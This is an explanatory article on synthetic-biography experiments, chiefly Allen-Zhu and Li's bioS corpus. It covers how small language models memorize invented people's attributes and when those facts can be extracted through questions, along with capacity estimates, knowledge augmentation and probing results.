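# Synthetic-biography experiments on how language models store and extract facts

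## Why researchers train models on people who do not exist

Researchers use synthetic-biography experiments to study how language models, the systems behind chatbots, store and retrieve facts. They invent people, write a short biography of each, train a small model from scratch on the biographies, and then test whether it can answer questions about those people. The best-known version comes from *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023). Later groups have reused or adapted its invented people, and some have disputed what the results mean.

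Researchers train models on invented people because a correct answer about a real person doesn't show how the model learned it. If a chatbot names Hodgenville, Kentucky, as Abraham Lincoln's birthplace, the answer may have come from one of the many biographies of Lincoln in its training text, or from a quiz or homework page that asked and answered the same question. Jurafsky and Martin's textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (2026) describes both routes for the question of who wrote *The Origin of Species*, noting that models train on many lists of factoid questions and also on many books and web pages about Darwin. Allen-Zhu and Li count an answer as extracted knowledge only if the model draws it from text like the biographies. A model that just recalls questions it has seen answered will fail on any fact that nobody has yet turned into a question.

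Allen-Zhu and Li point out that deleting the questions and retraining would require a filter that also catches closely related questions (where did Lincoln grow up?) and the same questions in French or broken English. Current filters do not manage this. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper from the developers of a family of open models, describes scanning all their training data for overlap with 208 benchmarks, or standard test sets, and removing the documents that match. For questions, a match means a shared run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words). The paper adds that the scan will miss any paraphrased or translated item.

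In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of the model Olmo 3 for reworded equivalents of test items. They then tested how many of these equivalents would be removed by the filters that several AI laboratories have described. The best single filter removed 6.5%. The test items were programming problems, but a short factual question can be reworded in at least as many ways, so there is little reason to expect filters to do better on questions about Lincoln.

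Working backwards from a model's answer does not reliably show where the model learned a fact. Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) note in *FictionalQA* that it is hard even to count how often a real fact appears in a training corpus. Finding a document that states the fact also does not prove that the model relied on it. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) describes an attempt to trace an 8-billion-parameter model's answers to individual training documents. The documents that stated a fact were not always the ones that most influenced the model's answer, although the two sets aligned more closely as models improved.

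Invented people avoid the difficulty because no web page can contain a question about them. Zucchet and colleagues, who adapted the same biographies in *How do language models learn facts?* (2025), give a second reason for using them. No fact in the data follows from any other, so a correct answer must come from recall rather than inference.

### How a language model learns from text

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens. A common English word is usually one token, while an unusual surname may take several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. To generate text, it picks a likely token, appends it to the text and repeats.

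Training runs real text through the model and scores each prediction with a loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, a probability of 0.5 a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.6. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that can be changed, to lower the loss. The loss on a biography depends only on how well the model predicts the biography's words in order, so this training does not reward answering questions.

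The models in these experiments are mostly transformers, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, call the standard architecture for large language models. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Allen-Zhu and Li's smaller model has 768 numbers per vector, 12 layers and 124 million parameters in all. Each layer has two main parts:

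- **Attention** brings information from earlier positions in the text to the current one. It computes a weighted sum over those positions, with larger weights for the ones that match the current position best.
- **The feed-forward network** then processes each position separately.

Both parts add their output to the existing vector. The vector at a given position and depth is called the hidden state, and the model computes its next-token probabilities from the hidden state after the last layer.

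Information in such a model flows only from left to right. If a biography opens with a person's name, the hidden state at the end of the name cannot contain anything from the sentences that follow, so any information it holds about that person's employer must come from the model's parameters.

Pretraining is the long first phase of training, when a model learns to predict a large body of text. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples aimed at some task, such as pairs of questions and answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every parameter, while low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the pretrained parameters and trains a small addition to some of them. Hu, Shen and colleagues, including Allen-Zhu and Li, introduced this method in *LoRA* (2021). It replaces a matrix W with W + BA, where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. If W is 768 by 768, it has 589,824 entries.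 With eight columns in B and eight rows in A (a "rank" of 8), the two together have 12,288.

Allen-Zhu and Li tried both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Heavy fine-tuning can overwrite what a model learned earlier, but LoRA leaves the original parameters unchanged. So when a LoRA-tuned model fails to produce a fact, fine-tuning is unlikely to have erased it.

### The people of bioS

Allen-Zhu and Li's main corpus, bioS, describes 100,000 people. A program gives each person a first, middle and last name from lists of 400, 400 and 1,000 names, and rejects any full name it has already used. The lists allow 160 million combinations, but on average 250 people share each first name and 100 share each last name, so the model has to use the whole name to tell people apart.

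Each person then receives six attributes. The program draws five of them independently, with every value equally likely. Birth dates combine 200 years (1900 to 2099), 12 months and 28 days, which makes 67,200 possibilities. There are 200 American birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The sixth attribute, company city, is the location of the employer's headquarters, so it is the only fact in bioS that follows from another.

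Each person's attributes are drawn at random, without regard to plausibility. Many of the people have birth dates in the future, and someone with a music degree may work for an oil company. Allen-Zhu and Li did not fact-check the biographies and did not need to, because their models start with no knowledge of the world that the data could contradict.

Another program turns the attributes into prose, one sentence per attribute. For each sentence it picks at random from a stock of templates: 46 for birth dates, 49 each for birth cities and universities, 52 for majors, 47 for employers and 48 for company cities. That gives about 13 billion ways to word a whole biography. In the basic version of the corpus each person has a single biography, averaging 73 tokens, with the six sentences always in the same order. The full name appears once, at the start, and pronouns do the rest. An entry of this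 kind might read:

> Marian Tobias Kestrel was born on March 9, 1974. She spent her childhood in Durham, NC. She graduated from Oklahoma State University. She majored in Music. She was employed by Microsoft. She worked in Redmond, WA.

Six questions go with it, one for each attribute. The last column of the table gives the score that blind guessing would earn.

| Attribute | Possible values | Question | Answer | Blind guess |
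|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | What is the birth date of Marian Tobias Kestrel? | March 9, 1974 | 0.0015% |
| Birth city | 200 | What is the birth city of Marian Tobias Kestrel? | Durham, NC | 0.5% |
| University | 300 | Which university did Marian Tobias Kestrel attend? | Oklahoma State University | 0.3% |
| Major | 100 | What major did Marian Tobias Kestrel study? | Music | 1% |
| Employer | 263 | Which company did Marian Tobias Kestrel work for? | Microsoft | 0.4% |
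| Company city | Set by employer | Where did Marian Tobias Kestrel work? | Redmond, WA | 13.7% |

Synthetic biographies are thin compared with real ones. Kirchenbauer and colleagues find them formulaic, and partly for that reason built their own collection of invented news stories, blog posts and encyclopedia entries. Allen-Zhu and Li made a companion corpus, bioR, in which a Llama model writes the biographies from the same attributes. Zucchet and colleagues defend the artificial data by arguing that small models trained on it store and use knowledge much as large language models do. The formulaic text is one reason this empirical claim might not hold.

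### Biographies for everyone, questions for half

The model trains on the biographies of all 100,000 people and on 300,000 question-and-answer pairs about 50,000 of them. The test uses questions about the other 50,000, the held-out people. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the expected answer exactly, so a synonym or a partial date is marked wrong.

In two-stage training, researchers first train the model on the biographies and then fine-tune it on the question-answer pairs. Developers build chatbots in a similar way, with a long pretraining phase followed by instruction tuning. In mixed training, the model sees the biographies and the question-answer pairs together from the start.

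Splitting the population this way addresses two objections. A model trained only on biographies might fail a question just because it had never seen the format. The 50,000 people with questions let the model learn that a question about a birth city calls for a city and a state abbreviation, and that the answer comes straight after the question. The model cannot learn where Marian Kestrel grew up from these people's answers, because the program drew her attributes independently of everyone else's. If she is a held-out person, her biography is the only training text that connects her with "Durham, NC", so a correct answer has to come from there.

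A high score on the trained half is weak evidence that a model has learned the question format, because it could get every training question right by storing 300,000 separate answers. Comparing corpora gives better evidence. Allen-Zhu and Li kept the questions and the fine-tuning procedure the same and changed only how the biographies described people, and accuracy on the held-out half rose from below 10% to above 96%. If the question format had been the obstacle, rewriting the biographies should not have removed it.

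### Memorized and extractable

The experiments depend on distinguishing memorized facts from extractable ones. A model has memorized a fact about a person if it reproduces the fact when given the training text that precedes it. The fact is extractable if the model can give it in answer to a question, when the training data contained no questions about that person.

Kestrel's birth city is memorized if the model, given her biography up to "She spent her childhood in", continues with "Durham, NC". The city is extractable if the model answers "Durham, NC" when asked "What is the birth city of Marian Tobias Kestrel?", even though she is a held-out person.

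A model that can complete a person's biography may still fail to answer a question about it, even though someone who can recite a friend's biography can usually also say where the friend grew up. The biography prompt contains the person's name, birth date and the exact wording that led up to the city in training, while the question contains the name and wording that appears in no biography. A model could complete the biography by linking "Durham" to the whole preceding string, including the date, and that link would not help it answer the question.

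Kirchenbauer and colleagues make a similar distinction in different terms. They call it verbatim memorization when a model reproduces a training passage exactly, and factual memorization when it can answer questions about facts it was trained on only through documents. The word "extractable" can confuse readers of both literatures, because researchers who study verbatim memorization also use it, to mean text that a model can be made to reproduce.

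### What guessing would score

A model's score on the held-out questions should be compared with what it could get by guessing. For five of the six attributes, guessing scores close to zero, as the table shows. The exception is company city, because 13.7% of the 263 employers have their headquarters in New York. A model that had learned nothing about any individual could answer "New York, NY" every time and be right in about one case in seven. Averaged over the six attributes, guessing scores about 2.7%, and most of that comes from New York.

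Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's measurements check only the first token of an answer, which makes guessing much more successful. Guessing the most common first token is right 37% of the time for universities, presumably because so many of their names begin with "University". For birth dates the first token is the month, so a guess is right one time in twelve, or 8.3%. The guessing rate is 14.8% for company city, 4% for major, 2.5% for birth city and 1.5% for employer. A first-token accuracy of 38% is therefore barely better than guessing for universities but would be a strong result for employers.

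Researchers can calculate the baseline for bioS before training from its lists of names, cities and companies. Other invented facts do not always allow such an exact baseline. Kirchenbauer and colleagues used fictional events that had to sound plausible, so they put each question to a strong language model that had no access to the documents. In their multiple-choice tests, they kept only the questions that this model could not answer.

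## One biography per person: facts that are memorized but cannot be asked for

Allen-Zhu and Li ran their central experiment on the basic version of bioS, with a single biography per person and the sentences always in the same order. They trained a model with 124 million parameters on these biographies and nothing else, until it could complete almost any of them. They then fine-tuned it on the questions about half the people and tested it on the other half, where it answered 9.7% of the questions correctly.

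### Good recall, bad answers

The biographies total about 7.3 million tokens. Each of the 80,000 training steps covered 96 sequences of 512 tokens, so the model went through the corpus about 540 times. By the end of training, it predicted the first token of an attribute correctly more than 99% of the time when given the preceding text of the biography.

Fine-tuning ran for another 50,000 steps on questions about 50,000 people, with no further biographies. With full fine-tuning, the model learned to answer nearly all of these questions. This ability did not generalize to the held-out people, although the model could complete their biographies just as well as the others.

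Most of the 9.7% comes from birth dates, which the model got right for 33% of the held-out people. It averaged about 5% on the other five attributes, where guessing would score 3.2%.

In the abstract of the conference version, Allen-Zhu and Li give the accuracy without knowledge augmentation as 0%. Their own mean is higher, and the 33% score on dates cannot be luck, since there are 67,200 possible dates. Accuracy on the other attributes is close to 0%.

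Exact-match scoring may hide some partial knowledge, such as birth dates with only the day wrong, and the 9.7% score doesn't show how often that happened. But strict scoring cannot explain the failure, because many majors are single words, which leave little room for partly correct answers, and scores were much higher under the same rule once the biographies changed.

Birth date does better because its sentence always comes straight after the name. When the model learns to predict "March 9, 1974", the only earlier text that sets Marian Kestrel apart is her name, since thousands of people share each sentence template. Her university comes later, after her birth date and birth city. Those two allow 13.4 million combinations, so fewer than one person in a hundred shares both with anyone else. The model can therefore predict the university from the date and city with a loss just as low as if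 it had used the name. But a question gives only the name, so that link doesn't help the model answer it. Allen-Zhu and Li's probes of the model's hidden states support this explanation.

### Attempts to rescue the facts

Bad fine-tuning could cause a failure like this, so Allen-Zhu and Li varied the procedure. For full fine-tuning, they tried three learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters), each with two settings of weight decay (how strongly training pulls the parameters towards zero), and reported the best of the six results. For LoRA, they tried ranks from 2 to 32 on two of the attention matrices and from 0 to 128 on the embedding layer, which turns tokens into vectors.

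LoRA did slightly better than full fine-tuning, but no setting came close to solving the problem. A high rank on the embedding layer helped, while a high rank on the attention matrices was not essential. The paper's explanation is that the embedding layer has to adjust to a new kind of text. This seems plausible, since the bioS biographies use only 3,275 of the tokenizer's roughly 50,000 tokens, and a word like "What" would rarely appear in a biography.

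They also trained a larger model for longer, with 682 million parameters (about 6,800 for every person in the corpus) and 1,350 passes through the biographies. It failed too, so the 124-million-parameter model probably didn't fail just because it was slightly too small or needed a few hundred more passes. The result is weaker evidence about models a thousand times larger, which nobody trains on biographies alone.

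Left-to-right prediction may also be a cause, since the trouble seems to come from what precedes each attribute. To test this, Allen-Zhu and Li built a variant that works like BERT, an older type of language model that learns to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. They trained it for almost twice as many steps as their original model.

The variant did well on birth dates and majors and badly on the rest, even with more varied biographies. When training hides "Bellevue" in "Bellevue, WA", the state next to it is an easy clue, so the model learns to link the two parts of the answer instead of linking either to the person. The month, day and year of a birth date give no clues about each other, and most majors are a single word, so for those attributes the model has to rely on the name.

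### Enough room for every fact

The model may have run out of space. We can check this with arithmetic because every attribute in bioS is drawn at random from a known list. One bit distinguishes between two equally likely options, so an attribute with V equally likely values takes log₂ V bits.

| Item | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 16.04 |
| Birth city | 200 | 7.64 |
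| University | 300 | 8.23 |
| Major | 100 | 6.64 |
| Employer | 263 | 8.04 |
| Company city | Set by employer | 0 |
| Pronoun | 2 | 1.00 |
| **Total per person** | | **47.6** |

For 100,000 people, that makes 4.76 million bits. Reciting the biographies takes more, because the model must also store the names and the wording. The names add about 10.6 bits per person, by Allen-Zhu and Li's formula from a later paper in the same series. Choosing one of the 13 billion possible wordings adds another 33.6, which brings the whole corpus to about 9.2 million bits.

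The later paper, from 2024, estimates that a well-trained transformer can store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. At that rate, a model with 124 million parameters could store 248 million bits, 27 times what it needs to recite the corpus word for word.

The estimate is based on the attribute loss, which is the model's loss on the tokens that state an attribute's value. A model that has learned how common each value is, but nothing about any individual, has an attribute loss of 47.6 bits per person if the loss uses base-2 logarithms and includes the pronoun. This is the no-knowledge baseline. The number of bits learned per person is the baseline minus the trained model's loss, so a model with a loss of 10 bits per person has learned 37.6 bits per person. A model that has learned only the year of a birth date still gets some credit.

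Names get the same treatment, and the total divided by the number of parameters is the capacity ratio:

> capacity ratio = [N × (log₂ N₀ − name loss) + N × (log₂ S₀ − attribute loss)] / P

N is the number of people in the corpus, N₀ is the number of possible names (160 million), S₀ is the number of possible combinations of attribute values, and P is the number of parameters. Both losses are totals per person, in bits. Even a perfect model has a name loss of log₂ N, because it cannot predict whose biography comes next. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, for randomly generated facts and ignoring small terms, a model that reaches given losses must have at least as many bits in its parameters as this formula gives.

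They then trained models of 1 million to 500 million parameters on corpora of 10,000 to 10 million people. Each fact appeared 1,000 times during training. The best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter, and none stored more than 2.3. When a corpus held less than about 1.8 bits per model parameter, the model learned nearly all of it.

The figure of 2 bits depends on several conditions:

- With 100 exposures instead of 1,000, the best models store about 1 bit per parameter.
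- Rounding the trained parameters to 8-bit numbers costs almost nothing, but rounding them to 4-bit numbers cuts capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.
- Removing every feed-forward network makes no difference after 1,000 exposures, but after 100 it lowers capacity by a factor of more than 1.5.
- Useless text does the most damage. When seven-eighths of the training tokens described people who almost never appeared twice, capacity for the useful facts fell twentyfold at 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of each useful biography reduced the loss to a factor of two.

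Allen-Zhu and Li extrapolate from the figure of 2 bits per parameter that a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more knowledge than the English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined. The prediction holds only if the model is trained sufficiently on every fact, and the result for useless text shows how much harder this is with an ordinary web corpus. It is much easier with bioS, because the model trained only on biographies and had 540 exposures to each person, which is between the two exposure levels in the paper.

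Other experiments give different estimates of capacity per parameter. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) estimates 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter for models trained on random sequences of tokens. Storing each parameter in 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra space went unused. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), which tries to infer the size of closed models from how many facts they know, combines the two estimates into a range of 2 to 4 bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gives a lower figure of 0.78 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorize random labels.

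All of these figures suggest that the model had enough space. Allen-Zhu and Li count only 88 million parameters in the same architecture when they leave out the embeddings of tokens that bioS never uses. Even with that count and the lowest constant, the model has room for 69 million bits, more than seven times what the corpus needs.

Allen-Zhu and Li repeated their capacity experiments on a corpus with one fixed biography per person, and the best models again stored about 2 bits per parameter, though slightly less than with varied biographies. They had earlier found that facts from this kind of corpus are almost impossible to extract. A model can therefore store about as many facts as its parameters can hold and still be unable to answer questions about them. With varied biographies, most of the stored facts could also be extracted. The number of correct answers fell noticeably short of the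 number of correct completions, by a factor of 1.2, only for models at the limit of their capacity.

*Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1* (Allen-Zhu, 2025) reuses the capacity test to compare model architectures. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) applies it, with the same 47.6 bits per person, to models that pass their vectors through the same layers several times.

### Describing the same person several ways

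Since nothing they did after pretraining helped much, Allen-Zhu and Li changed the biographies themselves. They call the changes knowledge augmentation. All of them state the same facts in more than one way, and there are three kinds:

- New wording gives each person several biographies, each with freshly chosen templates.
- Shuffling puts the six sentences in random order.
- Repeating the full name replaces every "he", "she" or "they" with the person's name.

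With new wording and shuffling together, one of Marian Kestrel's other biographies might read:

> Marian Tobias Kestrel had a job at Microsoft. She took her degree in Music. She called Durham, NC her birthplace. She gained work experience in Redmond, WA. She studied at Oklahoma State University. She came into the world on March 9, 1974.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested 15 versions of bioS besides the basic one, using the same model and training settings and fine-tuning with LoRA each time. The table gives the mean accuracy on held-out people for the versions that best separate the effects of wording and order.

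| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One | Shuffled once | 4.4% |
| 1 | One | Standard | 9.7% |
| 5 | Five | Standard | 41% |
| 5 | One | Shuffled five times | 70% |
| 5 | Five | Each one shuffled | 96.6% |

The improvement does not come from extra training, because the number of steps stayed the same. A model with five biographies per person trained on each of them only about 108 times, while the original model trained on its single biography 540 times. Repeating the full name or increasing the number of wordings or shuffles also raised accuracy. A small model with the Llama architecture gave similar results, and the benefit also appears in the model-written bioR.

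The order of the facts matters more than their wording here. Using five wordings in the standard order changes the phrases around Kestrel's employer, but her birth date, birth city, university and major still come before it every time, so the model can still use them as clues. The score of 41% shows that new wording still helps, and Allen-Zhu and Li suggest that varied phrasing encourages the model to focus on the underlying facts rather than the surface of the text.

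Shuffling the attributes makes them less reliable as clues to the employer. In a random order, any given attribute has an even chance of coming before the employer, so the chance that it does so in all five biographies is 1 in 32. For at least 84% of people, none of the five other attributes comes before the employer every time. The name always comes before the employer, so a model that has to predict the employer in all five biographies does best to learn it from the name, which is also what a question supplies.

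A single shuffle makes extraction worse because each person still has only one biography. Its order is random but stays the same on all 540 passes, so the sentences before the employer remain reliable clues to it. In the standard order, the birth date always follows the name, but after one shuffle each attribute does so for only one person in six. If the model could extract whichever attribute came first about as often as it extracted birth dates before, it would answer 33% of one-sixth of the questions correctly, or 5.5%. This estimate is rough, since a birth date may not be as easy to learn as a major, but it is close to the measured 4.4%.

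In the capacity experiments, Allen-Zhu and Li found slightly more capacity when nearly every exposure had a new wording and order than when the model saw one fixed text 1,000 times, even though rewriting gave the model more sentences to learn. They think the fixed text wastes space because the model memorizes its sentence structure along with the facts.

### Questions from the start

Mixed training gives a very different result on the same single biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li measured 86.6% accuracy on questions about the held-out people, and augmenting the biographies made little difference. During training, the accuracies rose in an unexpected order. The model first learned to answer the training questions, then to recall the same people's biographies. Recall of the held-out people's biographies caught up later, and the ability to answer questions about them came last. The model seems to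 have learned facts from the questions, then learned how the biographies express those facts, and finally applied this to people for whom it had only a biography. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to studying to pass the test.

Mixed training shows that a single biography in a fixed order contains everything the model needs, and that a model of this size can extract facts from it. The model learns to answer questions that give only a name while it is storing the facts, which trains it to connect attributes to names. In two-stage training, it sees those questions only after it has stored the facts in some other way.

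This training mix is unusual, though, because questions and answers made up 80% of the tokens in the main experiment. Allen-Zhu and Li found that accuracy fell when the share was lower, especially with unvaried biographies. They note that the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange supplied 2% of the original LLaMA's training tokens.

The two formats can also interfere with each other. *Language models struggle with compartmentalization* (2026) describes 35-million-parameter models trained on biographies and question-answer pairs about 15,000 invented people, with ten paraphrases per attribute type in each format. The models answered nearly all the questions correctly but did worse on the biographies, which the paper attributes to the formats competing for limited capacity. If those profiles hold about as much information as the ones in bioS, they need less than a million bits, while 2 bits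 per parameter would allow 70 million. A model may therefore run out of usable capacity far below the ceiling that Allen-Zhu and Li measured.

A commercial chatbot's training doesn't closely resemble either of these experiments. In the two-stage version of bioS, the model's training data contained no questions until fine-tuning. Web training data contains many questions about many people, mixed in with the articles that answer them, but it may well include only one page about a given obscure person and no questions about them.

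## Where the attributes sit relative to the name

A model trained on one biography per person can complete Marian Kestrel's biography but cannot answer a question about which university she attended, probably because it learned to predict her university from the preceding sentences rather than from her name. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training probes, small classifiers that predict a person's attributes from the model's hidden states.

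### Reading the model at six points

In position probing, Allen-Zhu and Li feed a biography into the trained model and read the last layer's hidden state, a list of 768 numbers, just before each of the six attributes. In "She majored in Music", they read it at "in". They then train a classifier to use this state to predict the attributes still to come. Six positions and six attributes allow up to 36 prediction tasks. If every biography keeps the standard order, only 21 remain, because the others would predict attributes the text has already stated.

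The model stays frozen, and training adjusts only a few parts around it. The main one is a linear classifier, which scores each possible answer with a weighted sum of the 768 numbers and picks the answer with the highest score. With 263 employers to choose from, it has about 202,000 weights. A small layer in front of it rescales the numbers. Training also makes a rank-2 change to the embeddings. Each token gets two trainable numbers of its own, which shift its vector along two directions that all tokens share. This change adds about 102,000 trainable numbers.

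The probes train on 50,000 of the people and are tested on the rest. For birth dates, the probe predicts only the month, because there are more possible dates than people to train on. For the other attributes, the paper reports accuracy on both the first token and the whole value. The results are similar, except that long values such as university names are harder to predict in full. The table gives first-token accuracy. "One attribute early" means just before the attribute that precedes the one being predicted.

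| Attribute | Guessing | One biography, one attribute early | One biography, just before | Five shuffled wordings, before any attribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birth month | 8.3% | n/a | 100% | 100% |
| Birth city | 2.5% | 5.9% | 100% | 100% |
| University | 37.0% | 37.1% | 99.2% | 100% |
| Major | 4.0% | 5.4% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Employer | 1.5% | 2.4% | 99.5% | 99.9% |
| Company city | 14.8% | 69.1% | 100% | 99.8% |

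The near-perfect scores just before an attribute are inevitable. The model almost always produces the attribute correctly, so its last hidden state at that point must contain the answer. The scores at earlier positions are more informative. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer scores 1.2% just before the birth city, 1.3% just before the university and 2.4% just before the major, all close to guessing. It scores 99.5% at the last token before the employer.

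With five shuffled wordings, all six attributes are readable before the text has stated any of them. At that point the model has seen only the name and a few words such as "was born on", so the information must come from the name.

### A chain of clues

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that the model trained on one biography per person has learned the wrong associations. It has learned something like "the person born on March 9, 1974 who went to Oklahoma State University works for Microsoft" instead of "Marian Kestrel works for Microsoft".

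That example is only an illustration, because the probes do not show which clues the model uses. Just before the major, the text has already given the birth date and the university, but probe accuracy for the employer is still only 2.4%. The model may also need the major, or it may look up the employer only when it reaches the employer's sentence.

In this corpus, each person's sentences keep the same templates on all 540 passes, and the templates for the first four sentences allow about 5.7 million combinations. A model could therefore also nearly identify Kestrel from the phrasing of her biography, without using any of the facts in it. This may partly explain why new wording improves extraction even when the facts stay in the same order.

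During training, the earlier facts were always present as text when the model predicted the next one. A question supplies only the name, and the model has to answer immediately. Because the birth date depends on the name, the model could in principle recall Kestrel's birth date, use it to find her birth city, and continue from there to her university, but training never required it to recall the earlier facts itself before predicting a later one.

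The probe results suggest that the model cannot take several of these steps without writing out the intermediate facts. Just before the birth city, when the birth date is already in the text, a probe can read the city from the hidden state with 100% accuracy but does no better than guessing on the university. The city may become available only in the last layers, too late for the model to use it to look up another fact. Once the city is in the text, the model can read it back and take the next step, but a model asked directly about the university has to answer without writing the city first.

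### Between the two extremes

Other versions of the corpus fall in between. With five wordings in the standard order, the birth city is 44.6% readable before any attribute has appeared, the major 42.0% and the employer only 5.5%. With one wording shuffled five times, the employer reaches 97.0% at the same point, although the birth city reaches 58.0%. The model trained on the shuffled corpus also gave better answers after fine-tuning. Even without shuffling or new wording, repeating the full name in every sentence makes the employer 53.1% readable just before the birth city, three sentences before the employer appears. That may be because the name is in the same sentence as each fact.

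The pattern is not perfectly regular. With two wordings in the standard order, the birth city is 70.7% readable at the first position, well above the figure for five wordings. The major, however, is more readable with five wordings (42.0%) than with two (18.9%).

When each person has one biography with the attributes in random order, a probe at the first position identifies the employer 21.4% of the time. This is clearly higher than for the standard order, even though the model answers fewer questions correctly. Most of the 21.4% comes from people whose employer happens to be listed first. This is the case for one person in six, and the probe should be right almost every time for them because the model is about to state the employer. If the probe only guesses for everyone else, it will score 17.9% overall. The same calculation for birth city gives 18.8%, close to the measured 19.2%. Very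 little of the probe's early accuracy therefore comes from a link between the name and an attribute that appears later.

### Facts that come in pairs

To study these dependencies more closely, Allen-Zhu and Li built a corpus in which the attributes come in pairs. The birth date always comes before the birth city, the university before the major, and the employer before the company city. The pairs appear in random order, the wording varies, and the full name appears only in the first sentence. They made versions with one, two and five biographies per person and sorted the probe results by which other attributes the text had already stated.

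The second fact in each pair depended heavily on the first. A probe could predict the birth city much better once the birth date had appeared, and the same held for the major after the university and the company city after the employer. Training on more biographies per person weakened this dependence, but even five did not remove it.

Part of this jump comes from the design. The two sentences of a pair are always adjacent, so the only reading between them is taken just before the second fact, when the model is about to state it anyway. The low accuracy before the first fact appears is more informative. When each person has two biographies with all six sentences shuffled, the birth city can be read with 99.9% accuracy before any attribute appears. Fixing the order within pairs removes much of that accuracy, even though the order of the pairs still varies.

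The company city has an additional problem because it follows from the employer. Once the model has read that Kestrel works for Microsoft, it can predict the city from the general fact that Microsoft is in Redmond. Learning 263 such facts is enough to predict the company cities of all 100,000 people, so the model has little need to store the city with the name. Allen-Zhu and Li use this to explain why company city has the lowest question accuracy of the six attributes across their template corpora.

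Even when every sentence repeats the full name, company city is only 58.8% readable at the first position with five wordings in the standard order, while the other five attributes are at least 98.1% readable. Shuffling the sentences, which often puts the company city before the employer, raises the company city figure to nearly 100%.

### Giving the model only a name

Position probing uses the text of the biography, so a phrase like "was born on" may help the model retrieve a fact. Allen-Zhu and Li therefore ran a second test, name-only probing, in which the input is just a starting token, the person's full name and an ending token. They trained a linear classifier to predict each attribute from the last layer's hidden state at the ending token.

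A name on its own is an unusual input for a model that has read only biographies, so this probe makes a larger change to the embeddings. The change has rank 16, which adds 16 trainable numbers per token and about 816,000 in total. For models trained on bioR, the rank is 32. Everything else in the pretrained model stays frozen. Raising the ranks to 64 and 128 made no meaningful difference.

Name-only probe accuracy closely follows question accuracy across corpora. Fine-tuning can usually teach the model to give an attribute as an answer when a linear classifier can read that attribute from the name, and usually fails otherwise. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that knowledge augmentation leads the model to store attributes almost linearly in the hidden state next to the name. "Linearly" means that a weighted sum is enough to recover them, without the rest of the biography.

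### Why hiding words does not fix the problem

Allen-Zhu and Li's BERT-like variant, which did well only on birth dates and majors, has the same architecture as their original model, except that every token can attend to every other token, including later ones. The training procedure selects 15% of whole words at random. It replaces 80% of these with a mask token and 10% with a random word, and leaves the remaining 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original words.

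This training teaches the model to associate "Bellevue" with "WA" rather than with the person, because the procedure leaves "WA" visible about 86.5% of the time when it hides "Bellevue". A question about someone's birth city hides both words, which rarely happened in training. The model answered such questions poorly even though it was given the number of tokens in the answer.

Name-only probing gave matching results for this model too. Attributes that it could answer questions about were also readable from the name.

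Later work suggests that the failure came from hiding a fixed share of the text during training, not from two-way attention. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, trained models on 10,000 people from the same kind of corpus and tested whether they could produce a birth date from a full name. Models trained with 15%, 40% or 85% of the text hidden scored 0%, 8% and 4%. A model trained with a randomly chosen share hidden each time scored 100%.

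Varying the share of hidden words helps with "Bellevue, WA" because it often hides both words together. If the share is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, "WA" is hidden in two-thirds of the cases where "Bellevue" is, compared with 15% of them when the share is fixed at 15%. When the share is high, the person's name may be one of the few useful clues left.

The two papers report different results for birth dates. With a fixed masking rate of 15%, Allen-Zhu and Li's BERT-like model did well, while the corresponding model of Kitouni and colleagues scored zero. This is possibly because Allen-Zhu and Li masked whole words and also trained their model on questions with the entire answer masked, which would have given it practice at filling in complete dates. An ordinary left-to-right model also scored 100% in the later test, since the birth date comes after the name. The test therefore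 shows that random masking rates correct a failure of fixed ones, but not that they would do so for employers or universities.

Pan, Hahami and colleagues (2025) tested more attributes in *Diffusion-Inspired Masked Fine-Tuning for Knowledge Injection in Autoregressive LLMs*. They fine-tuned existing models on 100 biographies of this kind and scored answers by the share of expected words they contained. Without any rewording of the biographies, Llama 8B, which processes text left to right, scored 12% on questions that give the name and ask for an attribute. LLaDA, a model of similar size trained to fill in varying amounts of hidden text, scored 89%.

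They then trained Llama on a similar task, in which it saw a biography with some of the words hidden and had to write out the original, and its score rose to 97%. Llama still read from left to right, so the improvement must have come from the training task. When they replaced the partly hidden biography with random tokens, the benefit disappeared. These models already knew English and could follow instructions, so the result does not show that the same method would work for a small model trained on biographies alone.

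### What the probes can and cannot prove

The match between name-only probing and question accuracy is not very surprising, because the two tests are similar. Both give the model a name and train it on examples to produce an attribute. With LoRA fine-tuning, both also freeze the original parameters and make a low-rank change to the embeddings. The probe adds a new classifier at the end, while fine-tuning adjusts some attention matrices and uses the model's own output layer. Name-only probing is therefore partly a second way to measure whether a fact is extractable, and it provides weaker evidence about why. Position probing is more independent because it probes the model as the model processes an ordinary biography.

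A high probe score can also come from the probe itself, for example because it has memorized its training examples. Belinkov (2021) reviews this problem in *Probing Classifiers*. One standard check, from *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), is to train the same probe on randomly assigned labels, which it can learn only by memorizing. The probe's selectivity is its score on the real task minus its score on the random one.

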